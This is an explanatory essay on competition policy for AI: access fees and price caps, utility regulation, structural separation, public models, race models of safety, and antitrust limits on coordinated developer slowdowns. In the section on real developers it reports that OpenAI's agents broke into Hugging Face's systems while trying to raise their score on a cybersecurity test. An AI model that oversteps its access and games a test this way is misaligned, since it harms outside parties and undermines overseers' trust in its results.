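Here α is the share of spending that goes to the sector using AI, F is the fixed cost of running a business there, φ is the fixed fee the supplier charges each business for access, and σ measures how readily customers switch between businesses. The middle ratio falls when access fees reduce the number of businesses, which gives customers less choice. With α = 0.5 and σ = 3, living standards rise by 11.8% if AI cuts unit costs by 20%. If the access fee is a quarter of F and payments abroad reduce national income by 5%, the gain shrinks to 0.4%. A slightly higher fee would leave the country worse off than it would be without AI.

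### Which assumptions matter

The loss of national income depends on the profits going abroad. That condition may describe Portugal or Kenya well, but it fits the United States much less because the leading providers are based there. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, who edited the book containing the paper, present double harm in their introduction as a result about countries that import AI. If the profits stay at home, national income can rise, but the clerk may still lose, because the people who receive the profits spend more on care and restaurants and push up those prices.

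The claim that a price rise hurts displaced workers a second time depends mostly on the assumption that companies adopt AI fully or not at all. If insurers could replace some clerks and keep others, a higher fee would save jobs. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Price of Intelligence*, arguing that a developer concerned about stable employment should at first charge more than the most profitable price, especially if its AI may displace people on low incomes. Real businesses probably fall between these two cases. A company that has closed its claims department will not reopen it over a small price rise, but it might delay closing another department.

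The effect of a higher AI fee on wages also depends on how easily care homes and restaurants can use clerks in place of skilled staff. If they can do this easily, a higher fee lowers the real wages of both groups. If they need the two in nearly fixed proportions, clerks may even gain, because skilled staff return from the insurers and need clerks to work with.

The theory has one supplier, while American businesses can choose among three large providers and many open-weight models. Athey and Scott Morton acknowledge that open models could limit a supplier's power. They did not use data to estimate the size of any effect, so their result shows that double harm is possible but not how likely it is.

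Catherine Tucker, an MIT economist and the paper's discussant, raised a different objection. In an interview for Technology Policy Institute's *Monetizing AI* (2025), she described the worry as a "double whammy" of lost jobs and a monopolist who takes the gains, and said that the outcome depends on how companies make money from AI. In the late 1990s, people feared that Microsoft would charge firms such as Disney large sums for a prominent place in its browser. Instead, advertising ended up paying for much of the internet, and users got most of it free. A monopolist that funds its chatbot through advertising might harm consumers much less than one that keeps raising a monthly subscription.

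Tucker's point about chatbots is a good one, but Athey and Scott Morton wrote about AI sold to businesses. Tucker treats that as a separate case, in which the outcome depends on how competitive the sellers and their business customers are. This is close to what the theory implies. She also said that entering the market had proved much easier than people predicted. She disclosed in *How does competition policy need to change in a world of AI* (2024) that she has consulted for many technology companies.

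### Why capping one fee may backfire

Suppose a firm makes 100 units of its product, and AI saves it $3 a unit but costs the provider $1 a unit to supply. The total gain is $200. The provider can take all of it by charging $1 a unit, which covers its costs, plus a $200 access fee. If a regulator caps the access fee at $50, the provider can still take the full $200 by charging $2.50 a unit.

| Rule | Charge per unit | Access fee | Provider's profit | Firm's total gain | Firm's saving on one extra unit |
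|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $1.00 | $200 | $200 | $0 | $2.00 |
| Access fee capped at $50 | $2.50 | $50 | $200 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Access fee banned | $3.00 | $0 | $200 | $0 | $0 |
| Access fee capped at $50, unit charge at $1.50 | $1.50 | $50 | $100 | $100 | $1.50 |

Capping only the access fee brings the firm no gain and raises its cost per unit by $1.50. The firm considers that cost when it sets its own price, so its customers will probably pay more. The firm keeps some of the gain only under the rule that limits both charges.

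Economists often consider access fees harmless because a provider that can charge one does not need to inflate the charge per unit. Athey and Scott Morton disagree because their theory lets firms enter and leave the market. In the example, a smaller firm that makes 50 units would gain $100 from AI priced at $1 a unit, so it would not pay a $200 access fee. Unless the provider offers a lower fee, the smaller firm has to compete without AI against a larger firm that has it.

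For now, the example fits API sales poorly. The Toulouse economists note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge developers by the token with no access fee, and interpret this as a sign that the companies prioritize growth over short-term profit. A provider could change this quickly, for instance by requiring a minimum annual payment for its best model.

### What has happened to firms that use AI

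So far, the evidence on market power is mostly about firms that use AI rather than firms that develop it. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (July 2026), which treats the two groups separately, found no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted older, non-generative AI. Generative AI seems to offer smaller firms opportunities, though firms that were already more capable have an advantage.

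By contrast, firms that patent more AI inventions have raised their markups (the gap between price and cost) faster, particularly in information technology, where AI is often the product itself. Sales are also more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated. These are correlations, and one would expect a firm with a valuable invention to have a higher markup. But they suggest that competition authorities should worry more about companies that sell AI than about those that buy it.

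In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft published by the San Francisco Fed, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) compared AI use with the sales and markups of listed companies in almost 90 American industries over a longer period. Their proxy for AI use was the share of job advertisements that list AI skills. The table shows how much more each measure rose in an industry where AI use grew by one standard deviation more than in others.

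| Measure | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales share of the largest firm | 8 percentage points | no clear difference |
| HHI | about 30% | no clear difference |
| Average markup | about 5% | about 4% |

Large companies adopted AI first, and in the earlier period the industries that used it more became more concentrated. The link with concentration then disappeared, while AI use was still associated with higher markups. So AI may have stopped helping the largest firms gain market share, but customers still don't seem to be getting all the savings.

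Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a simulated economy. When AI gets cheaper, large firms that already use it expand, which raises concentration, but smaller firms also start using it and win back customers. In the simulation, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. A Census Bureau survey found that about 18% of American businesses used AI around the start of 2026, so the researchers expect concentration to fall. The forecast is fragile because adoption in their simulated economy is 15.2%, almost at the peak. Other surveys also find much higher adoption, at 70% of firms or more.

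They also calculate that a subsidy of about 3% of the revenue of AI-using firms would do the most good, worth about 0.35% of consumption. The simulation assumes that new AI suppliers keep entering until none makes more than its entry cost, whereas the market for frontier models is an oligopoly. The result is therefore of little help in judging the power of model providers, though it looks like an argument against taxing or restricting AI.

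### Controlling prices

Limiting both the access fee and the charge per token would directly address overcharging, and Athey and Scott Morton find that it can raise a country's living standards if displaced workers also find productive jobs. They advise limiting both, and evidence from American banking supports this. When regulators roughly halved the fee that large banks could charge shops for debit-card payments in 2011, banks recovered part of the money by raising charges on current accounts.

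A bigger problem for price caps is how fast prices can fall. When Britain privatised its telephone monopoly in 1984, the regulator made it cut its main prices by 3% a year after inflation. If the price of a given AI capability falls a thousandfold in two years, a cap that was right in January is more than five times too high by July. To cap the price of the newest model, a regulator would also have to estimate how much of the training cost each customer should pay, and too low an estimate would discourage the provider from training the next model. Tokens also don't measure a fixed amount of work, so a provider could comply with a cap on the price per token but charge more per answer by training its model to give longer ones.

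The countries with the strongest case for price control may be the least able to impose it, because a foreign provider can leave. Meta, for example, has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since 2023 rather than pay publishers under a new law. Athey and Scott Morton add that a country loses bargaining power as its own firms lose the ability to work without AI. A provider would find it harder to leave several countries that negotiated together.

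### Treating providers as utilities

Utility regulation usually goes further than a price cap. The company must serve everyone on reasonable terms, and a regulator approves prices that cover its costs plus a fair return on its investment. These rules address exclusion as well as high prices, and include duties like those in the neutrality bill. American states have regulated electricity companies this way for more than a century.

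A guaranteed return can encourage waste. If the regulator allows a 10% return on capital that costs the company 7%, every unnecessary $1 billion data centre adds $30 million a year to profit. Utility regulation suits a business with one supplier and slow technical change, such as a water company. The natural-monopoly argument would support it for language models if one provider pulled far ahead, but the leading companies still overtake each other. The US airline industry may be a closer precedent. A federal board controlled its fares and routes until 1978, although several airlines could serve the same route, and average fares fell after the controls ended.

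### Separating models from clouds and applications

Structural separation would bar a company from owning businesses in two layers, so that a cloud company could not favour its own model and a model provider could not favour its own programming tool. Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) recommends it for cloud computing. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists a proposal for a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 US law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Congress repealed the law's main restrictions in 1999.

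Separation removes the reason to discriminate, so a regulator need not inspect every slow response or unexplained refusal. But it doesn't stop a provider from overcharging everyone equally, and where both businesses have market power, each adds its own markup, a double margin that a merger would eliminate. Suppose customers buy 10 − p units of an application at a price of p dollars, and running the model costs $2 a unit. A company that owns both the model and the application would charge $6 and sell four units. If separate monopolists own the model and the application, the model provider charges $6, the application developer adds $2, and customers buy only two units at $8.

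The best precedent for separation is the 1984 break-up of the American telephone company AT&T, which split its local networks from its long-distance business. Rivals could then compete for long-distance calls on more equal terms, and prices fell. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods that they produced themselves, because railways that owned coal mines could squeeze out other mines. But in 1909 the Supreme Court decided that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it merely held shares. A similar law for AI would miss the cloud companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic unless it covered minority shareholdings. Covering them would also cut off a source of money for new developers.

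### Public computers and public models

A government can also add a supplier instead of regulating the existing ones. Public computers would help researchers and start-ups that cannot get chips, and a public open-weight model would limit what closed providers can charge. In the earlier example of difficult programming, if public money raised the open model's value to a customer from $60 to $80, the most the closed provider could charge would fall from $40.50 to $20.50. This lower limit would apply even to customers who never used the public model.

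The Vanderbilt group's research covers public AI programmes in nine countries, and one of its papers suggests turning data centres left idle by a future crash into a public cloud. Public models already exist. An international group of researchers trained BLOOM on a French state supercomputer in 2022, and Swiss public institutions released Apertus in 2025. The developers of both were unusually open about the training data, but neither model came close to displacing commercial ones.

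Cost is the main obstacle to a government building its own frontier model. It may spend billions on a model that is out of date by the time it is released, and most of the money would go to Nvidia and the other companies it wants to depend on less. Citizens might also distrust a model that their government controls. A cheaper plan would be to adapt existing open-weight models for schools, courts and hospitals, and to pay for computers that can run them. This would do little to lower the price of the best programming model, but it would give a small country an alternative when it negotiates with a foreign provider.

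## Would less competition make AI safer, and may developers agree to slow down?

If there were fewer developers, each might take fewer risks because it would have less reason to hurry. But fewer companies would control a dangerous technology, and fewer outsiders could expose their mistakes. Developers could instead stay separate and agree to slow down. American law probably forbids a binding agreement of that kind unless Congress permits it. Any company may still slow down alone, and all of them may ask Congress for rules.

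### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used game theory to show how competition could make developers careless. In their model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

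A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind losing to a rival, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and all choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so the cut brings a gain of εse/μ. It also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which costs the team ε/n, because it wins only one race in n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

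s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, teams in a two-team race take full precautions, but those in a five-team race choose s = 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time.

The table shows the chance of a disaster when e is 0.5. When μ is 5, capability matters much more than when μ is 1, and a weak team gains little by taking risks.

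| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one. Teams also tend to take more risks when they know how close their rivals are, so meetings where companies compare progress could do harm unless the companies also agree on limits.

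Nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, so these percentages can show the direction of an effect but aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that one winner takes everything, but the lead in language models has changed several times. It leaves out customers and regulators, and it assumes that precautions always slow developers down. In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, a reader objected that developers may need some kinds of safety to make AI work at all. For example, preventing a programming agent from deleting its customer's files makes it both safer and easier to sell.

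### Do real developers behave this way?

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but no developer paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

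Companies sometimes pause on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company may well pause after its own accident but refuse to slow down because of a danger that its rivals ignore.

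In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited that incident and AI's growing role in building its successors as reasons for the whole industry to slow down. He also thinks competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Outsiders can hardly check this account, and it flatters Anthropic, but the method he describes only works if employers compete for staff.

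### Power in fewer hands

A merger of the leading developers would end much of the race between them, but it would also remove most of the checks on whoever ran the merged company. A customer who distrusts Claude can now buy GPT, and an engineer whose warnings are ignored can join a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic also allow rivals to test their models. The Pentagon was able to drop Anthropic because other companies sold models it could use.

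A government that relied on one company for intelligence analysis, cyber defence and advice about AI itself would find it hard to punish that company. Relying on one company could also help political leaders who want to break the law. They normally need officials and soldiers to cooperate, and some refuse. If AI did more of their work, a leader might need only the cooperation of whoever controlled the AI, and one company is easier to pressure than ten. Having several developers gives some protection against both dangers, though less if they lobby as a group.

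Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting its leaders write the rules. Amodei had proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Karpf expects poorly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at the companies they watch. He points out that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them. He compares evaluators whom companies admit voluntarily to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, but companies can end a voluntary arrangement.

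### When is a slowdown an illegal agreement?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if there is an agreement. Companies need not sign anything, but acting alike without a shared plan is not enough. In 1939 the Supreme Court ruled against a Texas cinema chain and eight film distributors. The chain had sent all eight the same letter, naming every distributor, asking them to make competing cinemas charge a minimum ticket price. The Court held that the distributors had joined an illegal scheme because each took part knowing that the plan involved the others.

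Public remarks can be evidence of an agreement between competitors. Passengers accused four large U.S. airlines of coordinating to limit the number of seats, partly through comments to investors. A judge refused to dismiss the case in 2016, and two of the airlines later paid a total of $60 million to settle.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which means weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They normally condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court might put a formal pause in this category, since competitors would be promising not to develop or release products. The legal risk depends on the design:

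| Design | Legal risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test can still stop another's work |
| The companies promise one another to pause | High |

Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more credible, but they also help a plaintiff prove that there was an agreement.

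A safety motive may not protect developers who agree to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. The harm to outsiders distinguishes AI from engineering less than it seems to, since a badly designed bridge also kills people who had no part in the contract. Sharing a safety test or warning a rival about a security flaw carries much less legal risk, because neither limits what anyone sells.

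The Supreme Court decided in 1961 that antitrust law allows companies to lobby together, even for a law that would hurt their competitors. The case concerned railways that had campaigned jointly for laws against road hauliers. But the Court ruled differently in 1988 on makers of steel tubing for electrical wires, who had recruited 230 people to join a private standards body and vote against allowing plastic tubing in its safety code. Many governments copied the code into law, but the Court held that this did not protect the vote from an antitrust claim. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore jointly ask Congress for a law slowing AI development, but they risk a lawsuit if they agree to slow down before Congress acts.

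### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would require. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs seek an injunction and treble damages (three times the proven loss). The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents.

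| What the companies' leaders or staff did in public | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|
| Senior employees of several companies signed the July statement, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone | Coordination began to take shape months before September |
| Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, and the leaders of the other three companies responded favourably | This was an offer and its acceptance |
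| Amodei wrote that some safety talks would need a government waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that work could begin without one | The companies knew the legal risk and went ahead |
| OpenAI's policy chief said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | This confirmed the agreement |

The plaintiffs allege that slower progress harms subscribers by making a paid subscription less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. They also do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

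None of the four companies had commented when Huamani's story appeared the next day. No court had ruled by the end of September, so the agreement is still only alleged.

Supporting an idea in public is not a promise to carry it out. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training and that some coordination would need government support, which reads more like a proposal than a contract. The plaintiffs also sued too soon for subscribers to have noticed slower progress, though a court can forbid an illegal agreement before it does harm. The several weeks of joint work may be more awkward for the companies. The claim looks weak if they compared safety tests, but it would be much stronger if they discussed when to release their models.

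### The exemption request and the "moat"

AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In public, Amodei had asked only for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. The administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning that they were trying to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an antitrust exemption.

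Critics of big companies on the left and right reacted similarly. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it. Yet Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that earlier in 2026 senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, before further negotiations.

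Suppose three developers each earn $30 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and spend $20 billion of it on training new models. If all three halved their training spending and kept their customers, each one's profit would rise from $10 billion to $20 billion. A developer that slowed down alone would lose customers. Companies that cared only about profit would therefore want permission to agree on a slowdown, as would companies frightened of their own models, so asking for it is little evidence of a company's motives.

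A slowdown alone would shrink the leaders' advantage, because developers outside the agreement would have more time to catch up. It would protect the leaders from newcomers only if the limits also applied to those developers, or if new rules made entering the market more expensive. The administration's charge therefore fits a demanding licensing system better than a voluntary slowdown.

### Do safety rules keep newcomers out?

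Suppose testing and paperwork cost every developer $30 million a year. That would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its mid-2026 rate, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $60 million. It would hardly deter a newcomer that can pay billions for a frontier model, so the burden would fall mostly on smaller developers behind the frontier. At the frontier, delay could matter more than cost, because if approval takes three months, the leading company can keep selling its current model while a challenger waits to release a better one.

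European privacy law provides some evidence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the EU began enforcing its data-protection regulation in 2018. A week later, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. Concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%, largely because Google's and Facebook's shares grew. The overall effect disappeared by the end of the year, but it persisted among advertising suppliers.

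In June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The investor David Sacks dismissed the idea as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation offers some support to both sides. Flying is very safe and the industry is enormous, but Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners, partly because certification is expensive.

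Legislators can limit the burden by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. But a small company's model can still be dangerous, and better methods keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires. It would be safer to exempt small companies from annual reports but still require safeguards if a test shows that their model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Regulators could also reduce fees for small companies. The US drug regulator can waive its application fee of over $4 million for a small company's first drug.

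Shared testing would save more. If a good test costs $20 million to develop and $500,000 to run, ten developers would spend $205 million on separate tests but only $25 million on a shared one. A regulator could pay for it by charging developers in proportion to their revenue. Evaluators' salaries would then no longer depend on the companies they inspect, which would answer part of Karpf's objection. But every developer's testing would also miss the same problems, so independent researchers would still need access to the models.

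### Exemption, clearance or binding rules

The Justice Department and the FTC can tell companies in advance whether they intend to challenge a plan. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred such guidance to an antitrust exemption. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing routes give developers more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

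| Option | Protection from private lawsuits | Who sets the pace | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance clearance | None | The companies | Cautious lawyers may still advise against cooperation |
| Narrow exemption | Yes, within its terms | The companies, unless Congress appoints a supervisor | The companies may use it to collude on other matters |
| Mandatory limits | Yes, for whatever the law requires | Congress or a regulator | The limits may be badly chosen or soon out of date |

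Clearance is appropriate for shared tests and warnings about security flaws, which are probably lawful already. It would not have prevented the September lawsuit, because federal officials cannot bind private plaintiffs or the states. Congress gave joint research partial protection in a 1984 law. Companies that notify the government of a project face ordinary rather than treble damages, and courts must apply the rule of reason.

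Mandatory limits are the better way to control the pace itself. Felstead points out that obeying a law is not a conspiracy, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. A law would also bind developers that refused to join an agreement, and elected politicians would have to defend the limits. But Felstead doubts Congress will act soon. Until it does, a narrow antitrust exemption could help if it expired after a year or two, required officials to attend the developers' meetings, and excluded any discussion of prices or customers.

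*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Signing it at a ceremony with the president does not exempt the companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that government officials had known about it and gone along with it. In November, Amodei called for binding legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. An American law could not stop Chinese developers from continuing at full speed, so Amodei also wants the United States to seek an understanding with China. So far, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
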